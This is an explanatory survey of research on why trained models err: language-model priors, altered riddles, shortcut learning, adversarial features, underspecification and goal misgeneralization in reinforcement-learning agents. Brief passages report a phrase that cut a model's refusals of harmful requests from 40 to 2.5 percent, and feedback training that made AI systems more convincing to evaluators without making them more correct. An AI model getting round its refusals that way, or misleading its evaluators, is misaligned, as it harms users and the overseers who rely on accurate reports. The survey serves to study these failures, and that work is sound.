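McCoy and colleagues made three predictions from this reasoning. Models should do better when the correct output is a probable sentence, because the prior then favours the right answer. They should also do better on common tasks, because practice makes their reading more reliable. Finally, an improbable input should sometimes make the reading less reliable, but this effect should be smaller, since networks usually cope with new inputs that resemble familiar ones. GPT-4's results in 2023 fitted all three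 predictions:

| Task | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding the 13-place cipher | Probable sentence: 51% | Improbable sentence: 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Probable result: 97% | Improbable result: 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin, a children's word game | Common rules: 42% | Rare rules: 23% |
| Encoding in the 13-place cipher | Probable input: 21% | Improbable input: 11% |

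McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested five models on 11 tasks in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, the journal version from 2024. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the shift-cipher messages that used the three most common shifts, but under 3 percent of those that used any other shift. Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts, so it may have learned a more general method.

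In the 13-place cipher, "t" and "g" stand for each other, so GPT-4 could have produced the wrong answer "changed" by copying one letter without decoding it. But when the researchers replaced one word in each of many common sentences with a less likely one, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 restored a common sentence more often than they gave the correct one, which careless copying would not explain.

When given a 12-place shift cipher, GPT-4 decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". The first four words have the right lengths, so the model apparently used some of the evidence in the ciphertext and filled in the rest with ordinary English. Random errors would more likely have produced gibberish. The model read the cipher poorly because it lacked practice, but the way it filled the gaps looks like inference.

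### The same tests on a reasoning model

If models rely on the prior because they read unreliably, then working through a message letter by letter should reduce the prior's influence. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on an early version of o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason in writing before it answers. On rare tasks, o1 did far better than earlier models. For example, it formed acronyms from the second letter of each word with 99.9 percent accuracy, compared with 100 percent for the usual first letters.

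The probability of the answer still affected o1. On the cipher task, its accuracy ranged from 47 percent for the least probable sentences to 92 percent for the most probable. It also wrote more reasoning for improbable sentences, and far more for unusual acronyms than for usual ones, even though it got nearly all of both right. When the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that began with "i", o1 was better at alphabetical order than at the reverse.

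McCoy and colleagues suggest two reasons why reasoning did not remove the effect. The model generates its reasoning the same way as any other text, so common words can displace correct ones there too. If it works through several lines of reasoning, it may also select the one that ends in a more plausible sentence.

### Riddles with the trick removed

In 2025 and 2026, researchers looked for similar errors in well-known puzzles with small changes. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) includes a puzzle about opening and closing locker doors, rewritten to make the answer obvious, but Google's Gemini still gave the original answer, 10. The people who rewrote the puzzles were instructed to check that large models still failed on each one, so the collection shows that such errors exist but gives little evidence of how often they occur.

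Fascendini and colleagues compared 30 riddles with altered versions and also tested 100 people. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain.

| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models, without extended reasoning | 84.9% | 50.7% |
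| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

About nine in ten of the models' errors on altered riddles came from looking for a trick. The researchers tested how well the models had memorised each original riddle by giving them the first 40 percent and asking for the rest. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version.

This is strong evidence that training statistics predict the errors, because the researchers measured what each model had memorised instead of guessing what was in its training data. But it doesn't show that the models gave the changed words their proper weight. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered most of the altered riddles literally, which suggests that the wording contains enough evidence for a model that uses it well. The other models still answered as if there were a trick more than a third of the time.

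### A shortcut and a correct path

Hu and colleagues call such errors "inference misalignment" and propose a general theory of them. In their account, a model picks out a telling feature of the prompt, called a key, then retrieves the task that usually goes with that key and answers accordingly. In the car-wash question, the key "50 metres" leads to a shortcut path, in which the model chooses between walking and driving based on distance. The key "car wash" leads to the correct path, in which the model considers what washing a car requires.

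Their central theorem compares the probabilities of the two answers. In simplified notation, with s for the shortcut and c for the correct path, it says that, approximately,

P(answer_s | prompt) / P(answer_c | prompt) ≥ [π(s) / π(c)] × [q_s / q_c].

Here π is how often each path's combination of key and task appears in the pretraining data, and q is the probability that each path gives to its own answer. The theorem assumes that q_s, the value for the shortcut, is at least as large as q_c, the value for the correct path. If the shortcut is 200 times as frequent as the correct path, a model should favor walking by at least 200 to 1.

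The proof also assumes that the prompt does not change the odds between the two paths. By Bayes' rule, a sensible reasoner would multiply the right-hand side by how much better the prompt fits one path than the other. Someone who only wants advice on travelling 50 metres rarely mentions wanting to wash a car. If that detail favours the correct path by 1,000 to 1, and the prior is 200 to 1 against it, the odds become 5 to 1 in favour of driving.

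Without that factor, the theorem adds little, because Hu and colleagues define the shortcut as the more frequent path and assume that its answer has at least as much confidence as the other path's. The shortcut's answer must then be the more likely one.

They defend the assumption as describing cases where the two keys rarely occurred together in pretraining, so a model had little chance to learn how one should affect the other. This plausibly explains why a model ignores the evidence, but it doesn't make ignoring it reasonable. A person who has never heard the question can answer it by thinking about what happens at a car wash.

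Hu and colleagues also prove a weaker result in which the prompt matters. If the prompt can raise or lower the weight of each path by a factor of up to B, the shortcut still dominates when its prior advantage is greater than B². With B = 10, that advantage must exceed 100 to 1. This version is easier to accept, but it shows only that a strong enough prior beats limited evidence, not that the evidence in the car-wash question is, or should be, that limited.

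The error also fits the training data poorly. If a training document contained this exact question with a considered reply, the reply would almost certainly be to drive. "Walk" is right only for the broader class of questions about short trips.

### Similar scientists and everyday choices

TrapQA, the test that accompanies the theory, has two parts. One contains 2,925 questions, each about a pair of similar scientists. The researchers selected the pairs from 9,090 Wikipedia profiles, and Gemini wrote a description that fitted both people, followed by a fact that ruled one out. For example, the description of a theoretical physicist ends with the fact that this person never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The model has to choose between Albert Einstein and Edward Witten, and the right answer is Witten.

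The other part contains 500 everyday questions with two options each. In one, a payroll office scans receipts, a toll agency requires the original receipt for a refund, and the model must choose whether to give payroll the original or a copy. A copy is enough, but at least one model chose the original. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers.

| Model | Scientists, less or no reasoning | Scientists, more reasoning | Everyday questions |
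|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8 | 10.3 | 8.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 | 6.2 | 16.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2 | 10.6 | 36.4 |

Gemini's low error rate on the scientists may owe something to its role in writing the questions.

To check whether the models had the decisive facts, Hu and colleagues asked about each scientist separately, for instance whether Einstein had received the Nobel Prize in Physics. With less reasoning, Claude answered both questions correctly for 76 percent of the pairs, but chose the wrong scientist for 19 percent of those pairs. These mistakes made up 61 percent of all its errors. Some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses, since random guessing gets two yes-or-no questions right a quarter of the time, but luck is unlikely to explain most of these mistakes.

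When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, no model got more than 3.4 percent wrong, and six of the eight combinations of model and reasoning setting made no errors. This is hard to reconcile with the theorem's assumption that the prompt leaves the odds unchanged. Models nearly always followed the decisive fact when the prompt included it, but they seem to have difficulty recalling it when the question does not ask for it directly.

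Another result counts against a simple explanation based on frequency. If models tended to choose the names that appeared most often in training, they should make more errors when the wrong scientist is the more famous one, but they made fewer. With less reasoning, Claude's error rate was 17 percent in those cases and 34 percent in the others. Hu and colleagues conclude that the shortcut depends on a specific association, such as that between a person and an award, and not on fame. That may be right, but they could not count these associations in the companies' private training data. Models may also have learned more about famous scientists, which would make those scientists easier to rule out.

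### How much does the hidden requirement count?

Li and colleagues measured whether the need to bring the car affects how strongly a model favours walking over driving. They asked seven open models about trips to a car wash and to a coffee shop, where nobody needs to bring the car. For each destination, they recorded the log-odds of "walk" against "drive" at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres.

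The need for the car lowered the log-odds of walking by an average of 2.0 to 10.1, depending on the model, which multiplies the odds of driving by about 7 to 24,000. But for six of the seven models, the more likely answer was still to walk to a car wash 100 metres away. These models switched to driving only at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. In every model, the answers for the car wash followed much the same curve as those for the coffee shop, but the curve was lower.

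The following figures are invented to show how this works:

| Distance | Log-odds of walking for coffee | Change for the car wash | Total | Probability of "walk" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | +8 | −5 | +3 | 95% |
| 1 km | +5 | −5 | 0 | 50% |
| 5 km | +1 | −5 | −4 | 2% |

Under Bayes' rule, independent pieces of evidence are combined by adding log-odds. This is a good way to combine distance with, say, the chance of rain, and most choices between walking and driving in ordinary text probably involve considerations like these. But if the car has to be there, the distance no longer matters, and the models behave as though this strict requirement were one more consideration to weigh. Their method works for the usual question but not for this one, which gives the inference view a better explanation than the theorem does. But the experiment measured only how answers vary with prompts, so the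 models may compute them in some other way.

GPT-OSS-120B was the only model that consistently chose to drive to the car wash, but it reached this right answer through the same faulty treatment of the requirement as the other models. It had only a weak preference for walking, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, so a small change was enough to tip it toward driving.

Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions, differing by at most a few words, to separate good reasoning from a general preference for the cautious option. For example, changing "couch" to "lamp" can remove the need for a vehicle. A model that reasons correctly about the requirement should change its answer when the requirement disappears. The table shows how often people and some of the models chose the more demanding option, such as taking a vehicle.

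| | When necessary | When unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |

The figures for people are somewhat flattering, because the researchers used the same people's ratings to select the questions.

All ten models tested chose the demanding option when it was unnecessary more often than they failed to choose it when it was needed. A habit of taking the easy shortcut cannot explain those unnecessary choices. The models did worst on questions like the car-wash one, where an object had to be at the destination. They answered 73 percent of these correctly, compared with at least 92 percent for questions with other requirements. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they said to drive only 46 percent of the time.

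### Does longer reasoning remove the effect?

Reasoning helps most when a model needs to recall a fact or work through steps. In TrapQA, it cut Claude's and DeepSeek's errors on questions about the scientists by roughly three quarters, but it made little difference to GPT-5.2 and did not help Gemini. On the 100 pairs, Li and colleagues tried three instructions on four models: think step by step, list the necessary conditions, or break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations of model and instruction clearly helped, and the gain was small. Some of these models may already have been reasoning by default, which would leave less room for improvement.

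Models sometimes notice that a request is impossible and still go along with it. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 1,145 impossible requests, such as using a slotted spoon to carry water, and included numbers that invited a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, pointing out the problem and refusing in 54.8 percent of cases. GLM-5.1 noticed the problem but went along with the request in 44 percent of cases. The researchers had kept requests that made a strong model fail, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use.

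Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the necessary knowledge but that the framing of the request suppresses it. They tested four models, using only failures in which the model had already noticed the problem. More than 90 percent of these failures disappeared when they told the models about the problem or asked about it without the original request. This does not show that models that missed the problem also had the knowledge. Going along with a request after seeing that it is impossible also looks more like excessive compliance than a misreading caused by a common pattern.

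Telling a model to check first whether a request was feasible raised the refusal rate considerably. But the benchmark contains only impossible requests, so a model that had become too ready to object would also have scored better. This kind of error appeared on the paired questions. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions, it was no better at identifying real requirements and more often identified ones that did not exist.

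The rest of the prompt can also cancel the benefit of reasoning. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car-wash question correctly in all 100 trials when its only instructions were a short reasoning framework. When two longer prompts included the same framework, it answered correctly in 6 of 20 trials with one and none of 20 with the other.

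## Why do models rely on features that only happen to go with the right answer?

In the car-wash question, models gave too much weight to distance, which is usually a good guide to whether to walk. Similarly, an image classifier that learned to recognise cows from photographs taken on grassland may miss a cow on a beach. In another case, a language model appeared to have learned to reason, but did no better than chance once researchers removed superficial correlations from the data.

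Both examples come from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. Standard tests rarely expose shortcuts because developers usually split one dataset at random into training and test sets. If the cows in the training set stand on grass, the cows in the test set do too.

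### When the shortcut is the best guess

Suppose a training set has equal numbers of cow and camel photographs. The animal's shape indicates the right label in 90 percent of them, because some animals are blurred or partly hidden. The background, grass or sand, indicates the right label in 95 percent. Suppose also that the two clues go wrong independently within each class.

When the clues conflict, exactly one of them is right. The probability that the background is right and the shape wrong is 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095, and the reverse has probability 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045. The odds favour the background by 19 to 9, so the best guess is always to follow it.

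| Rule | Accuracy in training | Accuracy where backgrounds are random |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the background | 95% | 50% |
| Follow the shape | 90% | 90% |

A network that follows the background here makes a sensible inference in all three senses. The training statistics predict its errors, no other rule does better in training, and it gives both clues their proper weight. People expect shape to remain reliable when the scenery changes because of experience that the photographs do not contain.

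*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar case, in which a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on ink marks that surgeons had drawn around lesions that doctors considered cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the image did not show, so the most accurate predictor for the training data had to use the ink. In practice, the network would see lesions that nobody had marked yet.

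The calculation also says how confident a model should be. When the clues agree, the odds are 171 to 1 in favour of their shared answer, or 99.4 percent. When they conflict, the background deserves only 68 percent. And this justification for using the background disappears as the shape becomes more reliable:

| Shape is right | Background is right | Probability that the background is right when they conflict |
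|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 68% |
| 95% | 95% | 50% |
| 99% | 95% | 16% |
| 100% | 95% | 0% |

If the shape is always right, the background adds no information, and a correct reasoner ignores it. Networks often use it anyway.

### Using the background when the shape is enough

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) looks for the simplest conditions under which models rely on spurious features, those that only happen to go with the right answer. It studies linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results, on tasks where the true feature always determines the label and the spurious feature has only two values. It finds two causes, both of which come from gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error.

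One cause, called a geometric skew, is a preference for small weights. With enough training, gradient descent on such a classifier tends toward the smallest weights that give every example a score above a fixed margin. Harder photographs need a larger weight on shape to reach that margin, and a large group usually includes harder photographs than a small one.

For example, let the background count as +1 if it matches the animal and −1 if it does not, and let every photograph need a score of at least 1. Suppose the hardest of the many animals on their usual background has a shape signal of 0.2, and the hardest of the few on the other background has a signal of 1. Two classifiers then get every training photograph right:

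| Classifier | Weight on shape | Weight on background | Overall size of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Shape and background | 1.67 | 0.67 | 1.8 |

The overall size is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Gradient descent favours the classifier with smaller weights, which uses the background to help with the hard photographs. If a cow with a shape signal of 0.2 appears on sand, its score is 0.2 × 1.67 − 0.67 = −0.33, so this classifier labels it a camel, whereas the shape-only classifier would have correctly labelled it a cow.

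The other cause, a statistical skew, is that training stops before gradient descent has corrected an early mistake. At the start, every photograph has about the same influence on the weights. If the background matches the animal in 95 percent of photographs, and background and shape are equally strong signals, the first step raises the background's weight by 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 for every 1 it adds to the weight on shape. The mismatched photographs later reduce the model's reliance on the background, but the corrections get smaller as the errors shrink.

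For a classifier with just these two features and an exponential loss, the weight on the background settles at ½ ln(0.95/0.05), or 1.47. The weight on shape keeps growing, but only with the logarithm of training time. The weight on the background is therefore about 39 percent of the weight on shape after 100 units of training time, 18 percent after 10,000 and still 11 percent after a million.

To test this in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each image, one whose spurious cue matched the label and one whose cue did not. They repeated the matching copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Repetition adds no harder images, so it cannot create a geometric skew. Networks trained on the unbalanced set still relied more on the cue than networks trained on the balanced one.

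Both skews are forms of inductive bias. A rule that uses only shape fits all the data, and the preference for small weights and the slow correction come from the training algorithm, not the photographs. Training statistics still matter. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that when neither skew is present, these classifiers do not rely on the spurious feature in such tasks. The errors are therefore predictable, even though the classifier weights the evidence incorrectly.

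### Simple features before accurate ones

A network may even prefer a spurious feature to one that predicts the label better. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a classifier needs to separate the classes using that feature. A feature is simple if one class has high values and the other has low ones, and more complex if the classes alternate in bands, so a classifier needs several cut-offs.

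In one experiment, each example had 50 features. One was simple and could predict the label 95 percent of the time. The other 49 were more complex, with seven bands each, but any one of them could predict the label perfectly. The networks relied only on the simple feature. They got about 95 percent of new examples right, but accuracy fell to 50 percent when the researchers shuffled that feature's values. When the researchers removed the simple feature and trained again, the networks learned the complex features and got every test example right.

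The networks could therefore learn a better rule, but did not while a simpler one was available. They got 98 to 99.9 percent of the training examples right, which suggests that they memorised many of the exceptions to the simpler rule. Relying on the simpler rule is hard to call a sensible inference, because the data clearly favoured the complex features. Even without any distribution shift, the networks did worse than a correct reasoner would have.

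A version with three bands shows how gradient descent can produce this. Suppose the banded feature is always 0 for one class and equally often −1 or +1 for the other, so it averages 0 for both. Early in training, raising the weight on this feature helps as many examples as it hurts, so the gradients from different examples cancel out. The gradients for the simple feature's weight all point the same way. Once the simple feature separates the examples by a wide enough margin, little error remains to drive further learning. Shah and colleagues prove that in a network with one hidden layer, the weights on the banded feature hardly move from their starting values.

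The same preference appeared in pictures that combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a vehicle. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four large image networks used only the digit, although one of them could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4 percent accuracy when the vehicle was the only clue. Swapping the vehicles did not lower the networks' confidence, whereas a careful reasoner who had always seen the two clues agree would have become less sure.

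These datasets are artificial, and what counts as a simple feature is less clear in an ordinary photograph. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier work used such data because there was no general, rigorous definition of a feature. They propose one and show the bias in networks with one hidden layer.

The architecture also affects which shortcut a network takes. Geirhos and colleagues trained a network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. A fully connected network, in which every unit receives input from the whole image, learned to classify by position and did no better than guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image, could not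 have taken this shortcut.

### Useful patterns that people cannot see

Some spurious features are invisible to people. An adversarial example is an input altered to fool a model, and it can look the same to a person as the original. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the alterations change real patterns that help predict the label in ordinary images, whereas many researchers had taken adversarial examples as a sign that networks were faulty. The paper calls the patterns non-robust features, because a tiny change can reverse what they indicate.

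To test this, they took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and altered each image until a trained network assigned it to a different class. They then relabelled the image with that class, so a picture that a person would still see as a deer might be labelled "dog". They trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled images and tested it on ordinary ones with correct labels.

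| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images |
|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% |
| Altered toward a random class | 63.3% |
| Altered toward a fixed class (for example, every deer toward "dog") | 43.7% |
| Guessing | 10% |

The new network's accuracy shows that the alterations contained patterns that real photographs of dogs also have. If the alterations had only exploited faults in the first network, the new one should have learned nothing useful about ordinary dogs. Different networks may learn the same patterns, which also helps explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another.

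One reply, *Robust Feature Leakage*, showed that when the target classes are random, the alterations can also include faint traces of features that people can see. The version with fixed classes rules this out as an explanation, because visible features there always point to the wrong class. A network that learned from them would call an ordinary deer a dog.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that fooled one network but not ten others. Standard adversarial examples fooled a newly trained network 52.1 percent of the time, while his did so only 0.8 percent of the time. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with his examples, the new network classified only 2.5 percent of ordinary images correctly. His examples apparently exploited faults of a single network and contained nothing useful. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), who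 ran the original experiment, agreed in *Discussion and Author Responses* that some adversarial examples are bugs. They maintained that fixing the bugs would not be enough, because useful but fragile patterns would remain.

The inference view works well for those patterns. A network that uses them does what training rewards, and the attacker creates a distribution shift by separating the pattern from the label. But the relabelling experiment does not show that networks weigh hidden and visible patterns correctly. When each original class always gets the same new label, both kinds of pattern predict the new labels perfectly, so the data don't favour either. When Nakkiran repeated the experiment with standard adversarial examples, the networks followed the hidden patterns on 24 percent of ordinary images and the visible ones on 40 percent. With a different way of limiting the alterations, the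 figures were 33 and 27 percent.

Another explanation concerns how networks store features. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap, which researchers call superposition. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues that an attacker can change one feature by altering many unrelated ones that overlap with it. On this account, the network errs because its features interfere with each other, not because of what it learned about the world.

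The two explanations are compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that networks trained to resist attacks drop their fragile features, so they have fewer features to store and those features overlap less. On an artificial dataset where the researchers chose which features were fragile, the networks dropped exactly those.

### Equally accurate models that fail differently

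D'Amour and colleagues trained networks in the same way on the same data in several fields and found that they often failed differently, so the training data alone did not cause those failures. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the training distribution but behave differently elsewhere.

Early in an epidemic, for example, the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is how fast the disease spreads and D is how long people stay infectious. Only this difference can be estimated from early case numbers. The growth rate is 0.2 per day if β is 0.3 per day and D is 10 days, but also if β is 0.7 per day and D is 2 days. The standard model predicts that 30 percent of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case and under 5 percent in the second. More early data of the same kind would not show which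 forecast is right.

The researchers looked for this in image recognition by training 50 copies of a network, changing only the random seed, a number that sets the starting weights and other random choices. They then tested the copies on ordinary photographs and on heavily altered ones.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Typical variation between copies (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
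| Strongly pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Very low contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

A copy's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of how well it would do on the altered ones, relative to the other copies. The training data cannot explain the differences between copies, since they all had the same data. But these differences are small compared with the average drop of 56 points on pixelated images. Most of that failure was common to all the copies, so it must have come from something they shared, either the data or the design of the network, and changing the seed cannot separate the two.

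The same work also tested BERT, an early language model from Google. Five pretrained copies, each finetuned 20 times, gave 100 models that identified whom a pronoun referred to with 96.0 to 96.5 percent accuracy. The models were then tested on sentences that mentioned two people, one of them by profession, and whose wording showed which one the pronoun referred to. Some models were much more likely than others to link pronouns with professions according to gender. The correlation between these links and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the models. The data contained the stereotype, but the random seed affected how much a model relied on it.

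Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, trained a transformer on strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. They then gave it prompts such as "abaa", which break the rule that an "a" never follows a "b". The model still made the number of a's and b's equal 43.7 percent of the time. Two models, one trained with helpful extra examples and the other with misleading ones, had the same test loss but behaved very differently on such prompts.

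This limits the inference view, because Bayes' rule determines how to respond to an unlikely prompt but not to one whose probability under the training distribution is zero. The training distribution implies no particular answer to "abaa", so only inductive bias can explain what an ordinarily trained model does with it. Reizinger and colleagues also prove that a model can come arbitrarily close to the ideal model of Xie and colleagues and still fail to learn from the examples in some prompts, because those prompts are too rare to affect the loss.

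### Shortcuts in language models

Large language models can still learn simple shortcuts. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a model trained on restaurant reviews that were filtered so that every positive review mentioned the ambiance and no negative one did. The model learned to predict a positive opinion whenever the ambiance came up. The rest of each review also revealed the writer's opinion, so the model could have learned to predict it without this cue.

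Sentence structure can be a shortcut as well. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, finetuned OLMo-2, a family of open language models, on about 21,600 sentences that linked pairs such as Paris and France. Each kind of link, such as a place and its country or a work and its genre, had its own grammatical pattern. The wording was deliberately vague, for example "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with". The researchers then tested the models with new wordings and with patterns borrowed from other subjects. The results for the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, were:

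| Sentence | Correct with the subject's own pattern | Correct with another subject's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Wording from training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words in the same grammatical pattern | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with different grammar | 84% | 50% |

Accuracy fell when the pattern came from another subject, which fits the inference view. The wording was vague, so the pattern was a good clue to the latent context, meaning the kind of link the sentence was about. If the pattern for genres appears with "Paris", the finetuning data suggest that the answer should be a genre. The antonym result is harder to defend as sensible inference. Opposite meanings made almost no difference with the usual pattern, although the model had learned from trillions of tokens of ordinary text that such words matter. Random words lowered accuracy sharply,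 so the model did not rely on grammar alone.

Shaib and colleagues also looked for this effect in models they had not finetuned. In judging the sentiment of tweets, OLMo-2's accuracy with synonyms fell from 85 percent on familiar patterns to 48 percent on unfamiliar ones, and GPT-4o's fell from 69 to 36 percent. But the researchers counted a pattern as familiar if the model answered correctly with the pattern's original wording, so a model that found some patterns hard for any other reason would also do worse on the "unfamiliar" ones. They call the GPT-4o result speculative because they could not confirm what data OpenAI had used.

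The same kind of cue can affect safety. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model refused 40 percent of 1,000 harmful requests. It refused only 2.5 percent when each request came after a phrase from its training data that asked for a question and a stream-of-consciousness explanation. No training example with this phrase included a refusal, so the model may have treated the phrase as a cue to comply. However, a phrase from maths exercises raised the refusal rate to 48 percent, so an unrelated phrase does not always make a model more compliant.

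Shaib and colleagues did not test models that reason in writing, so their results are weak evidence about the leading models of 2026. More recent work suggests that shortcuts remain a concern when interpreting test scores. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes evidence that models do better on published maths benchmarks than on equivalent new problems, and that the gap is larger for models that are more likely to reproduce the published examples. It also notes that a large gain in accuracy after finetuning may come from a shortcut instead of better reasoning.

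Researchers can only test for a shortcut if they know what to look for, and some are starting to automate the search for possible shortcuts. In *UNMASK* (2026), a language model reads examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns that a classifier might be using. It writes each pattern as a short program that returns true or false for any text, so researchers can check the whole dataset for it.

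## Why do trained agents pursue the wrong goal when conditions change?

When a classifier relies on a spurious feature, the damage is usually limited to a wrong label. An agent, meaning a program that takes a series of actions, can follow a shortcut for hundreds of steps, avoiding every obstacle on its way to the wrong place.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of this. By their definition, goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent earns little reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to pursue a different reward from the one used in training. To make "appears to pursue" precise, they compare two explanations of the agent's path. The path counts as goal-directed if

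Σ_R p(path|R) · p(R) > Σ_d p(path|d) · p(d),

where R ranges over possible goals and d over fixed rules that link what is in front of the agent to its next move. They tried this on artificial paths through a grid. A path that ran straight to the goal's old position had a 99.99 percent probability of being goal-directed. A path that wandered at random from an unfamiliar starting point had a probability of 7 percent.

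Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extend the definition to any learning system. They also require that the system be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little extra training or a different prompt would make it do so. They identify goals from behaviour alone, so a system can have a goal in their sense without representing it internally.

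In goal misgeneralization, an agent does badly in a new environment even by the reward it was trained on. A wrongly specified reward causes a different failure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. Those systems did well by a flawed training measure.

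Pursuing the wrong goal also differs from losing competence. When Shah and colleagues turned one agent's view upside down, the agent just got stuck. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains that the difference matters because, if an agent plans using an internal model of its surroundings, improving that model should make the agent less clumsy but may also make it better at pursuing the wrong goal.

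### Coins, keys and a misleading partner

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels where the coin was always at the right end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

The agent still picked up some coins, probably by accident. In a later version of the experiment, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found in *CoinRun* that a trained agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of new levels, while a program that always moved right got it in 55.50 percent.

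Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with randomly placed coins in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2 percent of levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. When Shah and colleagues instead placed the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each training level, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere in a level. The agent needed more variety in a similar experiment with cheese in a maze. The cheese lay somewhere in a region in the top right corner, and the agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

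In another game, the agent collected keys and used them to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the on-screen pictures of the keys it was already carrying.

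Shah and colleagues describe a failure that nobody had designed, in an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at the start. It gained reward for each correct sphere and lost reward for each wrong one. In training, it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow that partner. The researchers then paired it with a partner that always took a wrong order. The agent kept following and did far worse than an agent that moved at random, even though its inputs included the penalties it was receiving.

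Some of these failures are worse than others. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes comparing an agent's results with what would have happened without any agent. By that standard, running past the coin is only useless, while following the misleading partner is harmful.

### When the data favour neither goal

The CoinRun agent could have learned to reach the coin or to reach the right-hand end of the level. These goals correspond to two hypotheses about what earns the reward. Each training level multiplies the odds between them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the level's rewards are under one hypothesis than under the other. If the coin is always at the end, both hypotheses predict the same rewards, so the ratio is 1 and even a hundred thousand levels leave the odds unchanged. Inductive bias must then determine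 which goal the agent learns, as in the maze game where the exit is always in the corner.

On this reading, the agent's choice of goal is understandable. A person watching the same levels would probably guess that the coin matters, but only because of their experience with other games.

Inductive bias can also lead an agent to pursue only one feature of a goal that people would treat as a whole. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, apparently because it had learned to pursue the colour rather than the shape. To find out why, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in simpler mazes. When they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line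 to the gem, while others that differed only in their random seed still preferred the gem.

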